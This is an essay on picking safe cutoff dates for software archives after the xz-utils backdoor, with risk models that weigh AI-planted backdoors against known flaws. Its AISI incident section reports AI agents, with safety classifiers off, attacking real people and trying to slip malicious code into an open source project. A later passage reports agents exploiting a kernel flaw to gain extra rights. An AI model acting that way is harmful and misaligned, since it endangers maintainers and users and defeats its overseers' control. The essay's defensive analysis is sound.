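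The small distribution Progress Linux distinguished even more sharply between source and binaries. It returned to the source of 5.4.5, as Debian had. But its Git server and its main package server had both run the backdoored library, and one of them held a signing key. Progress Linux's *A backdoor in xz-utils (CVE-2024-3094)* (2024) reports that an audit found no sign of a break-in. The project still treated all its data and systems as compromised. It set up an offline machine on new hardware, made new keys, wiped its servers and began to rebuild every package. Rebuilding the stable release took until 8 April, and the older releases still had to be rebuilt.

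Progress Linux accepted source from November 2023 but not binaries or keys from March 2024, whatever source they came from. An archive needs one cutoff date for source, which depends on who could change the code, and another for binaries, which depends on what was installed on the build machine.

A binary built from xz 5.6.0 or 5.6.1 does not necessarily contain the backdoor. Julia's own builds of those versions did not use the packaging tools that the malicious build script looked for. A maintainer searched these builds for a byte pattern known from the backdoor and did not find it.

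### When the bad period began

Jia Tan added the malicious code to xz on 23 February, though Canonical gave the date as 26 February. Debian's changelog dates its first 5.6.0 package to the 26th, which also fits when the library reached Ubuntu's build machines. The 26th is a sensible cutoff for Ubuntu's binaries, but it would be three days too late for xz's source.

Debian's security advisory starts even earlier, listing packages as compromised from 5.5.1alpha onwards. Debian received that version on 1 February, three weeks before the payload existed in the repository. Daniel Richard G. (2024) quoted the advisory in *Sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, under an xz maintainer's request that Ubuntu adopt 5.6.1. Gentoo's *XZ utils* (2024) lists only 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 as vulnerable.

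The likely explanation is IFUNC, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. The backdoor needed it to take control. A packager wrote on Launchpad, Ubuntu's development site, that xz had no IFUNC support before 5.5.1alpha. If so, Debian's range would begin with the first package that supported IFUNC, and Gentoo's with the first that contained the payload. While an investigation is still going on, the earlier date is safer for an archive, and here it would have excluded only some test versions.

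### What each version would have brought back

Rolling back also restores old vulnerabilities. Two of them affect some candidates but not others. The table lists these two by CVE number, their identifier in the public catalogue of flaws.

| xz version | Date | Work by Jia Tan | CVE-2022-1271 | CVE-2025-31115 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5, original | March 2020 | None | Affected | Not affected |
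| 5.2.5 with Collin's patch | Patch from March 2022 | None | Fixed | Not affected |
| 5.4.1 | January 2023 | Early commits | Not affected | Affected |
| 5.4.2 | March 2023 | More commits, and the build | Not affected | Affected |
| 5.4.5 | November 2023 | Most of the commits | Not affected | Affected |
| 5.4.6 | January 2024 | Most of the commits, and the signature | Not affected | Affected |
| 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | February and March 2024 | The backdoor | Not affected | Affected |

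CVE-2022-1271 is a flaw in xzgrep, a script that searches compressed files. A file with a malicious name can make it overwrite other files or run commands. Collin's (2022) patch note for *xzgrep* lists the affected versions as all those up to and including 5.2.5, plus two development versions, one of which is 5.3.1, the version the Debian bug report recommended. The flaw came from a similar script in gzip, another compression program, so an archive with an equally old gzip would have it in both programs.

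OSV's entry for *CVE-2022-1271* contradicts Collin. It gives 5.2.5 as the version that fixed the flaw, and its list of affected versions stops at 5.2.4. A keeper who relied on that database would seal the original 5.2.5, believing it was safe. The developer's patch is better evidence, and checking it takes a few minutes for each flaw.

Collin wrote the patch on 29 March 2022, after Jia Tan had begun to contribute, so a cutoff in October 2021 excludes it. Debian added it to its 5.2.5 package on 10 April, according to Launchpad's *xz-utils 5.2.5-2.1 source package in Ubuntu* (2022). Julia's contributor made an exception for the patch after checking who had signed it, which seems reasonable because it is short enough to read in full.

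CVE-2025-31115 is a flaw in the part of liblzma that unpacks files on several processor cores at once. A malformed file can at least crash the program. The project's release notes (XZ Utils, 2026) list versions 5.3.3alpha to 5.8.0 as affected. That range includes every version that Debian, Gentoo and openSUSE returned to, but not 5.2.5. James (2025), in *XZ Utils*, stressed that Jia Tan had not introduced this flaw.

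Nobody choosing a version in March 2024 could have known about the flaw in the 5.4 versions, which James announced a year later. At the time, 5.2.5 had a known vulnerability and the 5.4 versions appeared to have none. By April 2025, a patched 5.2.5 had a better record than the 5.4 versions. An older version usually has more known flaws, but it lacks those introduced with later features.

Other discoveries do not help to choose between the versions. According to the release notes, CVE-2026-34743, a memory error that an AI security tool found, affects every version since 5.0.0. James (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.3 and a security fix*, passed on Collin's judgement that it probably cannot be triggered in any real program. In September 2026, James (2026), in *XZ Utils 5.8.4 and a security fix*, announced fixes for another memory error, which affects 5.8.3 and everything older, and for a new way of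 tricking xzgrep into running a command. Collin added these fixes to the code of the old series, including 5.2, but will not publish new releases of them.

Someone therefore has to apply the repairs to an old version, and Debian has been doing this for two of the candidates. Debian's *CVE-2026-34743* lists repaired packages of 5.2.5 and 5.4.1, because two older Debian releases use those versions. It lists none for 5.4.2 or 5.4.5. This is another point in favour of 5.4.1, although that version will keep needing repairs. On 4 December 2026, Debian's status page for the package, *xz-utils*, showed three unresolved security issues in the release that uses 5.4.1.

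### The copies that stayed

A rollback changes what people install from then on, but it doesn't remove the bad copies that already exist. A user noticed that one of Gentoo's installation files, dated 24 March 2024, contained an affected version of xz. In *pull images with compromised xz packages*, Ross asked Debian's cloud team to withdraw its ready-made system images. The request covered every image of Debian's unstable collection since 27 February, and those of its testing collection from 5 to 28 March.

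Some Debian container images still contained the backdoor in 2025 because their maintainers had decided to keep them as historical artifacts. This choice is defensible, but it endangers anyone who restores a system by picking a date in March 2024. An archive that keeps such images should store them apart from the trusted set and list their hashes as known to be bad.

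## What a snapshot from before capable AI rules out

The distributions that rolled back xz had a suspect, so they could base their cutoff on that person's first release or first patch. Someone who fears that AI systems have been planting backdoors has no such history, and can at best start from a rough date for when AI systems became able to plant them. People often compare material from before that date to the low-background steel that physicists used to salvage from old warships.

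### Low-background steel

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. Since the first nuclear test in July 1945, the air has carried traces of radioactive fallout such as cobalt-60, and some of it ends up in the metal. This matters to physicists looking for very rare particles, because their detectors can't distinguish the shielding's radiation from the signal. Steel from before 1945 lacks the fallout and is called low-background steel. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* describes a shielded room at an American laboratory whose walls, about 30 cm thick, are hull plating from the battleship USS Indiana.

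John Graham-Cumming, a programmer and board member of the internet company Cloudflare, applied the idea to human-made content. In March 2023 he set up a website that points to material from before AI-generated text became widespread. The artist and programmer Kyle McDonald had made a similar comparison on 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT came out, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (Pant, 2025). One worry behind the comparison was that language models trained on the output of other models might get worse. For people with that worry, any machine-written text may count as contamination, even if nobody meant harm by it. The keepers of a trusted archive care only about code that a person or an AI system planted to do harm.

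### A sealed copy and a new kind of attacker

A copy sealed before a kind of attacker existed cannot contain that attacker's work. If someone captured a program in 2020 and the copy has not changed since, no AI system built in 2025 can have put anything in it. The keepers can rely on this without knowing how well such a system hides its backdoors or how long they last, which they would need to know for any estimate based on latency.

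The earlier formula for *N*(*a*), the average number of latent backdoors in a snapshot *a* years old, can include this. Suppose that human attackers insert *r* backdoors a year, as before, and that AI systems started *T* years ago and have inserted *q* a year since then. Let *R*(*u*) be the chance that an AI system's backdoor is still hidden after *u* years. For a snapshot younger than *T*, the formula becomes

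*N*(*a*) = *r* ∫ₐ^∞ *S*(*u*) d*u* + *q* ∫ₐ^*T* *R*(*u*) d*u*

For any snapshot older than *T*, the second term is zero, whatever the values of *q* and *R*.

This example keeps the earlier made-up inputs of 0.2 human backdoors a year and a mean latency of three years, and assumes that AI systems have been inserting backdoors at three times the human rate since February 2025, with the same latency. A snapshot made today then holds an average of 0.60 human backdoors and 0.81 AI ones. A snapshot from just before February 2025 holds an average of 0.33 human backdoors and no AI ones. Going back another five years, to February 2020, removes only another 0.27 human backdoors. With these inputs, most of the benefit comes from choosing a snapshot from just before AI systems began inserting backdoors.

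Nobody knows the real value of *q*, and it may be close to zero. If it is, an old snapshot is still somewhat cleaner than a new one, but only because of its age.

As with any cutoff, only a proven capture date counts, not the dates written in the files.

### Which date counts as "before AI"

There are several candidates, because AI systems became able to do different things at different times.

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested lines of code while a programmer typed, and the programmer accepted or rejected them. It could not approach a project or submit a change by itself. The risk from AI in code from that period is mostly that a programmer accepted a flawed suggestion, which would be a vulnerability rather than a backdoor.

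ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. It writes code and fluent messages on request, which a human attacker can use to pass for a helpful contributor. A long campaign like Jia Tan's would take less work with a chatbot, so the number of patient human attackers may have grown since then.

Coding agents edit files, run programs and submit changes with little supervision. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, a daily count of agents' visible work on GitHub, starts with the launch of Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on GitHub, found that their use grew rapidly from March 2025. It also found that commits involving agents were larger than those by humans alone, which makes them harder to review.

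The table compares snapshots taken just before each of these dates, along with GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, an archive of public code from February 2020. The last two columns give estimates, based on the earlier invented inputs, of how many human backdoors each snapshot would still contain. The first uses the exponential curve and the second uses the heavier tail.

| Snapshot date | AI involvement it excludes | What it may still contain | Human backdoors, exponential | Human backdoors, heavier tail |
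|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2020, the Arctic Code Vault | Copilot, chatbots and agents | Earlier human backdoors | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| June 2021, before Copilot | Copilot, chatbots and agents | 16 more months of human work | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| November 2022, before ChatGPT | Chatbots and agents | Copilot's suggestions, and Jia Tan's first commits to xz | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| February 2025, before Claude Code | Widely used coding agents | Code that people wrote with a chatbot's help | 0.33 | 0.38 |

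A June 2021 snapshot would exclude the same AI tools as the vault's February 2020 snapshot, and it would include 16 more months of repairs. Simpler autocomplete programs existed before both dates, but they could not have planned an attack. The attraction of the vault's snapshot is that somebody actually made it at the time and put it out of reach.

If the feared attacker is an AI system acting by itself, a cutoff in the second half of 2024 looks early enough. The exact launch day of Claude Code would be too precise a cutoff, since companies have models before they release them, and a state or a laboratory might have built an agent privately. A margin of six months before the launch is a guess. Archivists who also worry about human attackers using chatbots have reason to go back to November 2022. The case for going back further because of AI is weak, since programmers had to accept Copilot's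 early suggestions and Copilot was not following a plan when it made them.

A cutoff as late as the summer of 2025 seems to let in little openly AI-written code from the packages that other software depends on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked at 5,682 GitHub repositories behind these packages and counted commits that openly declared AI involvement, for instance by naming an AI tool as co-author. The share was 0.48% in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. For public GitHub as a whole, Amplifying (2026) found a visible sign of an agent in 17.8% of the 1,990 most recent pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project can accept or refuse. The two studies cover different months and count different things, so they don't show exactly how far the critical packages lag behind.

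Both figures are minimums, because they miss people who use AI without declaring it. They are also weak evidence of the number of attacks, since nearly all of this code is presumably ordinary work and an attacker would have no reason to add the label.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models, an AI agent tried without being asked to get malicious code into a real open source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by running a security challenge on them 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, filters that block dangerous uses.

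In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions outside the task that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

The attempt on the open source project failed. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), a student, Sinan Can Demir, publicly warned the maintainer, who closed the request. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and, after more investigation, stated in October that the incident had caused none (AISI, 2026).

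These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no permitted solution. But agents behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. AISI also stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. That is only partly reassuring, because iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 by invitation, without the classifiers it builds into its public model, Fable 5.

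It is also unclear what the agent took to be real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes reruns of the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, so it would be unwise to treat this as a fault of one model that its maker can remove.

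This failed attempt shows that by July 2026 an agent could choose this kind of attack and pursue it over several days. It provides almost no evidence about how often such attacks succeed without being noticed. An attacker that succeeded 95% of the time would still fail in one attempt out of 20, so a single observed failure is compatible with nearly any success rate.

AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began. The alert came from general monitoring, not from a system built to watch the agents. Demir told Reuters about having doubts before a test in an isolated environment confirmed that the code was malicious. AISI describes the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases. A quieter attempt on a project with one tired maintainer, and no student who happened to look at the code, might have left no trace that anyone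 would think to investigate.

AISI has since searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. Such a search can find only earlier attempts by agents in AISI's own tests. There is no public evidence in this case of an AI agent successfully hiding a backdoor in open source software, but there would be none if the agent had hidden it well.

Agents were able to attempt this by July 2026 at the latest, and probably earlier. A snapshot from June 2026 would be older than the incident but not pre-AI in any useful sense.

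### What the Arctic Code Vault holds

GitHub, the largest host of open source projects, copied its active public repositories on 2 February 2020. The copy is on film in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, Norway, 250 metres deep in a mountain. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* gives the size as 21 terabytes on 186 reels. Most of the data is compressed and printed as QR codes, and each reel has a readable index and a guide to recovering the files.

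Not every repository was eligible. GitHub's *The Arctic Code Vault starts production* (2020) sets out three ways to qualify:

- any commit between 13 November 2019 and the day of the snapshot
- at least one star, which is a user's bookmark, and any commit in the preceding year
- at least 250 stars, however old the last commit

These rules favour projects that were active or popular. A small library with 40 stars that its author finished in 2017 is missing, even if thousands of programs depend on it. Libraries like that are common, and a program won't build without the libraries it needs.

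For each repository, the vault has the files that were on the default branch that day, usually the main line of development. GitHub left out binaries larger than 100 kilobytes, except in repositories with at least 250 stars. The vault has no development history. GitHub's advisers recommended including commit logs at a meeting in January 2020, but GitHub's description of the snapshot lists only the current files.

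The film reached the mine on 8 July 2020, five months after the snapshot (GitHub, 2020). The delay makes no difference to excluding AI, because Copilot was still almost a year away. But someone worried about human tampering would have to ask who could reach the data before the Norwegian company Piql wrote it to film.

### What someone could rebuild from the vault

With a working computer and a trusted compiler, someone could build many of the simpler programs in the vault, particularly those that need few outside libraries. Programs in languages such as Python need an interpreter instead of a compiler, and run directly from source. If another archive has a file said to date from early 2020, the keepers could also check it against the vault's film.

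Building a whole operating system would be much harder. The vault contains the source code of compilers, but that code must itself be compiled, and projects rarely keep the finished compiler in their repository. The keepers would have to get a compiler binary from somewhere else, with its own cutoff date and risk of a backdoor like Thompson's.

The versions are a problem too. Programmers usually choose a stable point and test it before a release, but the vault has whatever was on the default branch on a particular Sunday, which for some projects was half-finished work. It also has each library as it was that day. Programs that use the library may have required an older version, and a single mismatch could stop the build.

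A third difficulty would arise if someone later discovered a backdoor from 2019. When maintainers rolled back xz, they could look up when Jia Tan's work began and choose an earlier release. Maintainers with only the vault could not see who had written a line, when it was added or what the file looked like before, so they would have to cut out the bad code by hand or abandon the program.

Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, fills much of this gap because it keeps full development histories. In 2020 it held more than 130 million projects, about 100 million of them from GitHub. A recovery team would do better to start from such an archive, or from a Linux distribution's store of matched source and binary packages, and use the vault as an independent check. Neither starting point helps with closed software, such as the firmware inside a network card, unless its maker published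 it.

GitHub designed the vault to last for 1,000 years and planned to add a reel of works on microprocessors, semiconductors and pre-industrial technology to help readers in the distant future recreate computers. An organisation that wants to restore lost systems within weeks has different needs.

### Where the comparison with steel fails

All steel made with ordinary air contains fallout, which laboratories can measure. They test old steel too, instead of trusting its age. They can also order new steel that is clean enough. Electronic Design describes stainless steel made for PandaX-II, a search for dark matter, with about one millibecquerel of cobalt-60 per kilogram or less. One millibecquerel is one decay roughly every 17 minutes. No instrument can certify source code in this way, as the altered constants at Juniper showed.

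Backdoors are also rare. A new steel plate will contain some fallout, but a program chosen at random from 2026 very probably has no AI-made backdoor. For a single program, the drawbacks of using a version several years older may outweigh the benefit of avoiding one. But a risk too small to notice in one program can matter for a large archive. If each component had a one in 10,000 chance (an invented figure) of containing such a backdoor, an archive of 5,000 independent components would have a 39% chance of containing at least one.

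Steel made before the first atomic bombs can still be radioactive. For example, welders have contaminated some of it with rods containing thorium. Software from before capable AI can likewise contain backdoors, because people were writing them long before then. A copy of SolarWinds' Orion from January 2020 is older than every date in the table, but it could already contain the attackers' trial code.

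The comparison with pre-1945 steel does hold in one respect. According to Electronic Design, that steel is attractive because its radioactive history is simpler to understand. A pre-AI snapshot likewise has a shorter list of possible attackers. Its keepers still have to consider states, criminals and dishonest contributors, but they can leave out capable AI attackers, whose speed, patience and numbers nobody can yet estimate.

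A snapshot from before capable AI rules out AI only as an author of the archived code. AI systems are now good at finding old mistakes, such as the memory error in xz, so an attacker with such a system may not need a backdoor.

A programmer may have used an AI agent to write a 2026 backport that repairs such a mistake, whether or not they disclosed it in the commit. A 2020 program with 50 such repairs is no longer entirely pre-AI. The keepers could insist on repairs written without AI, but they would have to take the programmer's word for it. It is more practical to keep each repair small enough for a person to read in full, as Collin's patch for xzgrep was, and to store it separately from the sealed original.

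## What an older snapshot costs in known vulnerabilities

A copy of the Linux kernel from 2020 contains nothing planted by a modern AI system, but it contains every mistake that programmers had not yet found. People have since found and published thousands of them. *V*(*d*) measures the harm from these known flaws, and it generally rises as the cutoff date moves back.

### Which flaws count against a snapshot

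A known flaw counts against a snapshot if it entered the code before the snapshot date and became public afterwards. The snapshot doesn't contain flaws introduced later, and it already includes the repairs for flaws fixed earlier. The table shows this for five made-up bugs and two snapshots.

| Bug | Introduced | Made public and fixed | Snapshot from January 2018 | Snapshot from January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
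| A | 2015 | 2020 | Known flaw | Already fixed |
| B | 2012 | 2024 | Known flaw | Known flaw |
| C | 2021 | 2023 | Not in the code | Known flaw |
| D | 2023 | 2025 | Not in the code | Not in the code |
| E | 2016 | Not yet found | Hidden flaw | Hidden flaw |

Each snapshot has two known flaws. The newer one has bugs B and C, and the one from four years earlier has bugs A and B. The older snapshot lacks bug C, just as xz 5.2.5 lacked a flaw that all the 5.4 candidates had.

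Bug E is also in today's release, so for now it isn't a reason to prefer one copy over another. Once someone finds it, users of the current release will get a fix, but both sealed copies will have a third known flaw. A keeper who counts the known flaws in 2026 but needs the archive in 2029 should expect more by then.

### What AI systems found in 2026

Each Linux kernel release from 6.9 to 6.19 came with about 500 new CVEs (catalogued flaws). Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, citing a slide by the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, puts the figure at roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. TechSpot (2026) reads the same slide as about 1,000 for 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Both attribute the rise to AI tools. Some of these flaws may have been there for years, and the kernel did not suddenly get worse.

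Even by TechSpot's lower figures, the three releases from 7.0 to 7.2 account for about 3,500 entries, compared with 5,500 for the eleven releases before them. A copy from just before 7.0 therefore lacks many fixes, and going back further adds fewer missing fixes per release.

These counts overstate the danger. The kernel's own team has assigned the CVE numbers since February 2024, and its rule is to give one to "anything that fixes a weakness or an unexpected result". TechSpot reports that the vast majority of the entries are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

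In its mid-October search of the kernel, OpenAI counted only flaws that its AI agents had turned into working attacks. Markovic (2026) describes the steps in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. One group of agents selected the parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read those parts and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated virtual machines, and a further group tried to gain root access (full administrator rights) with the most promising ones. This last group produced 1,169 working attacks, which exploited 948 distinct flaws.

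The run cost $1,213,430, or just under $1,280 per flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* adds that the system generated a patch for each flaw. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. The search covered only the latest kernel, so it doesn't show how many of the 948 are also in a kernel from 2020 or 2022. It also doesn't cover flaws that developers had fixed before October, which an older copy would still have.

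*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes flaws that Anthropic's model found in other widely used software. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. The thousand-run search that found it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD gives a stranger on the internet full control of a server that runs a common file-sharing service. In the video library FFmpeg, the model found an error from 2003 that became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code.

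Bugcrowd reports that another AI system, made by the security firm Theori, found a flaw called Copy Fail in about an hour. The flaw lets anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. According to the *Copy Fail* website, it affects essentially every mainstream distribution with a kernel built between 2017 and the patch.

These four flaws were already in the code on all the pre-AI dates considered earlier, from February 2020 to February 2025. They are a reason to repair any of those snapshots, but not to choose one over another. The keepers would need a kernel from before 2017 to avoid Copy Fail by age alone, and a copy of OpenBSD from before 1998 to avoid the OpenBSD flaw.

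Public vulnerability lists also lag behind what people have found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open source projects and rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these serious ones and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, although only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. By convention, the finder keeps the details private for up to 90 days while maintainers prepare a fix. A copy sealed that month might therefore have had few publicly known flaws at first and hundreds by autumn.

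### How long flaws stay in the code

*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 6,464 kernel flaws lasted. The researchers traced each flaw to the commit that introduced it, then looked for its first fix in each of six long-term branches, the older kernel versions that developers keep repairing. A flaw that affected several branches counted more than once.

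The median time from introduction to fix was 5.4 years. More than 89% of the cases took over a year, and only 1.4% took less than a month. The median was 3.0 years in the newest branch (6.12) and 7.3 years in the oldest (5.4). Part of this gap comes from the age of the oldest branch rather than from slow repairs. Branch 5.4 dates from 2019, so most flaws in it were already several years old when the project began assigning its own CVE numbers in 2024.

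Severity made almost no difference to how long flaws lasted, though critical flaws had a longer median lifetime than minor ones. The keepers therefore can't assume that others had already found the worst flaws before the snapshot was made.

Vulnerability lifetimes vary between projects. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) used a different method to study 11 open source projects. The average lifetime was four years overall, but it ranged from about two years in the browser Chromium to about seven in the encryption library OpenSSL, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*.

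Both studies include only flaws that someone found, so they have the same truncation problem as the list of known backdoors. In the kernel study, many older flaws also appear to start in April 2005, because the project moved its code to a new system that month without the earlier history. The kernel data also end before the discoveries of 2026. When searchers suddenly improve, the average age of the flaws they find may rise for a while as they work through a backlog of old mistakes.

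### How a published fix helps attackers

Carlini and colleagues call the patch for a vulnerability "a roadmap to the bug". It shows which lines the developers changed, and someone who compares the code before and after can often work out how to trigger the flaw. In the kernel study, half of the fixes added four lines or fewer, so there was often little to read.

They tested this by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 public kernel flaws. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to use each one to write an attack that would gain full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One of them took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Outside such a test, SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a recently published kernel flaw in their machine and used it to gain extra rights.

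A security fix protects the people who install it, but it also shows attackers a flaw they can use against anyone who can't. An archive is especially vulnerable because its contents don't change and the public catalogue lists known flaws by version. An attacker who learns the cutoff date can look up most of the snapshot's known flaws in an afternoon. Keeping the date secret might help a little, but anyone who connects to a program can often find out its version.

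### A model of the trade-off

The keepers can add the cost of known flaws to the earlier formula for latent backdoors, with its insertion rate *r*, mean latency *m* and snapshot age *a*. Let *B*, written without a date, be the harm that one backdoor does. Let *k* be the amount by which the expected harm from known flaws grows with each extra year of age, after allowing for exposure, which is how much of the flawed code an attacker can reach on the machine in question. The total expected harm is

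*H*(*a*) = *r* · *m* · *B* · e^(−*a*/*m*) + *k* · *a*

Moving the snapshot date back removes backdoor harm at a rate of *r* · *B* · e^(−*a*/*m*) per year of age and adds harm from flaws at a rate of *k*. The saving shrinks as the copy gets older, while the cost stays the same. The total is lowest when the two rates are equal, which happens at

*a* = *m* · ln(*r* · *B* / *k*)

This holds only if *r* · *B* is greater than *k*. Otherwise even the first step back adds more risk than it removes, and the newest copy is best.

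The next table keeps the illustrative values *r* = 0.2 and *m* = 3 years, and sets *B* to 1 so that all harm is in units of one backdoor. The values of *k* are also invented, based on the assumptions that 1,000 flaws become public each year, that attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploiting each flaw they can reach, and that each exploited flaw causes as much harm as a backdoor. If attackers can reach 2% of the flaws, *k* is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.02.

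| Flaws in reach | *k* | Best age | Harm, newest copy | Harm, 3 years old | Harm, 6 years old | Harm at best age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 6.9 years | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 2.1 years | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0, the newest copy | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

The total stays close to its minimum over a range of ages. In the first row, any age from five to nine years gives a total within about 8% of the minimum, and in the second row, any age from one to three years is within 5%. The keepers can therefore choose a convenient date in the right range, such as the date of a well-tested release that still receives fixes.

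The range is harder to get right. Halving *k* or doubling *r* adds 2.1 years to the best age, so an error in *r* matters more here than it did when the keepers were comparing backdoors alone.

The shape of the latency curve affects the remaining risk more than it affects the cutoff date. With the heavier-tailed curve used earlier and *k* = 0.02, the best age is 6.5 years instead of 6.9, but the harm at that age is 0.32 instead of 0.20. If the keepers assumed the wrong curve, they would choose almost the same copy but misjudge how safe it was.

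The straight line *k* · *a* is also too simple. It overestimates the known vulnerabilities in very old snapshots, because a snapshot contains a limited number of hidden flaws and each can be discovered only once. Suppose that flaws stay hidden for four years on average and that each hidden flaw has the same chance of discovery every year. People will have found 53% of the snapshot's original hidden flaws after three years and 78% after six. A straight line that starts at the same rate would give 75% and 150%.

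The estimate may understate the harm from known vulnerabilities in copies from just before 2026, because AI tools found so many flaws this year. One correction is to add a fixed amount of harm to every copy that lacks this year's fixes. In the first row of the table, the old copy's harm is 0.40 lower than the newest one's, so the old copy would remain the better choice unless the added amount was more than 0.40. In the second row the difference is only 0.09, so adding anything more than that would make the newest copy better.

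### The older question of when to patch

In 2002, Steve Beattie and five co-authors used a similar model to decide when administrators should install a security patch. A new patch may be faulty and break the machine, but this risk falls as other people install it and report problems, while the risk of an attack on the unpatched flaw grows. Beattie's team concluded from data on patches of that period that the best times to install were 10 and 30 days after release.

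An archive's backdoor risk falls much more slowly than its risk of a faulty patch, because a faulty patch is usually noticed when it crashes something, while a backdoor's author tries to avoid crashes. The result is therefore measured in days for the faulty-patch model but can be measured in years for the backdoor model.

Faulty patches are still a problem. Bai, She and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 6,946 fixes for kernel bugs that an automated testing system had found. At least 4.1% of the fixes repaired another fix in the same collection, so archive keepers have reason to test each backport before adding it.

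The risk from known vulnerabilities has grown since 2002. Przymus and colleagues cite a study of 14,000 vulnerabilities from 1996 to 2006, in which 95% of the exploits were available within a month of disclosure. Exploits now seem likely to appear sooner, since an AI model needed only half a day to write one. Patches do not always arrive that quickly. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities in which 26.4% of the security issues remained unpatched 30 days after disclosure.

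Ten days is probably too long now to wait before fixing a serious flaw in a server on the internet. The one-week cooldowns that protect people from hijacked packages have the same drawback if they also delay security fixes. A sensible archive might therefore use code several years old and add carefully checked fixes within days.

### A compiler machine and a web server

A single value of *k* can't describe a whole archive, because the same flaw may be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another. In the kernel study, 1,438 of the 1,488 flaws with a severity score in branch 5.4 required local access, meaning the attacker must already be able to run something on the machine. Only 46 could be used over a network. These scores follow a nearly fixed template, so they are a rough guide at best. But Carlini and colleagues found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, although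 Mythos Preview could not turn any of them into a working attack.

An offline machine that only compiles software has no strangers logged in, so attackers can't reach most of the kernel's known flaws. They can still attack it through the files that people bring to it. A malformed archive could exploit a flaw in the program that unpacks it, and malicious source code could exploit a flaw in the compiler. If the keepers check those files, *k* might be close to the value in the first row of the table.

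OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The security firm Calif found one with an AI model, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. OpenAI and its partners spent two months coordinating the response, which included preparing protections before the details became public. A web server must accept input from anyone, so restoring one from a 2024 archive today without the fix would expose it to attacks on flaws that are now publicly known.

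Shared machines fall in between. For patching Copy Fail, Bugcrowd gave the highest priority to shared build machines and systems that run AI-written code, where a stranger's program may already be running. A physical or virtual machine serving a single customer could wait for the normal patching schedule.

Keepers can also lower *k* by leaving out code. TechSpot reports that earlier this year kernel maintainers removed a batch of old drivers and the whole ISDN subsystem, used for digital telephone lines, which eliminated dozens of CVEs. Someone who builds an older kernel can leave out the same parts without waiting for a fix or bringing in newer code.

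Isolation can lower *B* as well as *k*, so it doesn't always favour an older copy. A backdoor in a remote login program is of little use to an attacker who can't reach the machine. If isolation halves both values, the best age stays the same. A backdoored compiler does its damage offline, so *B* stays high while *k* falls, and an old compiler is the better choice under the model even when the newest web server is best.

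### When one flaw is enough

In the model, each flaw adds a little more harm, but an attacker who can take full control through one flaw doesn't need the others. An intruder with root access can usually do anything a backdoor would have allowed, including installing one.

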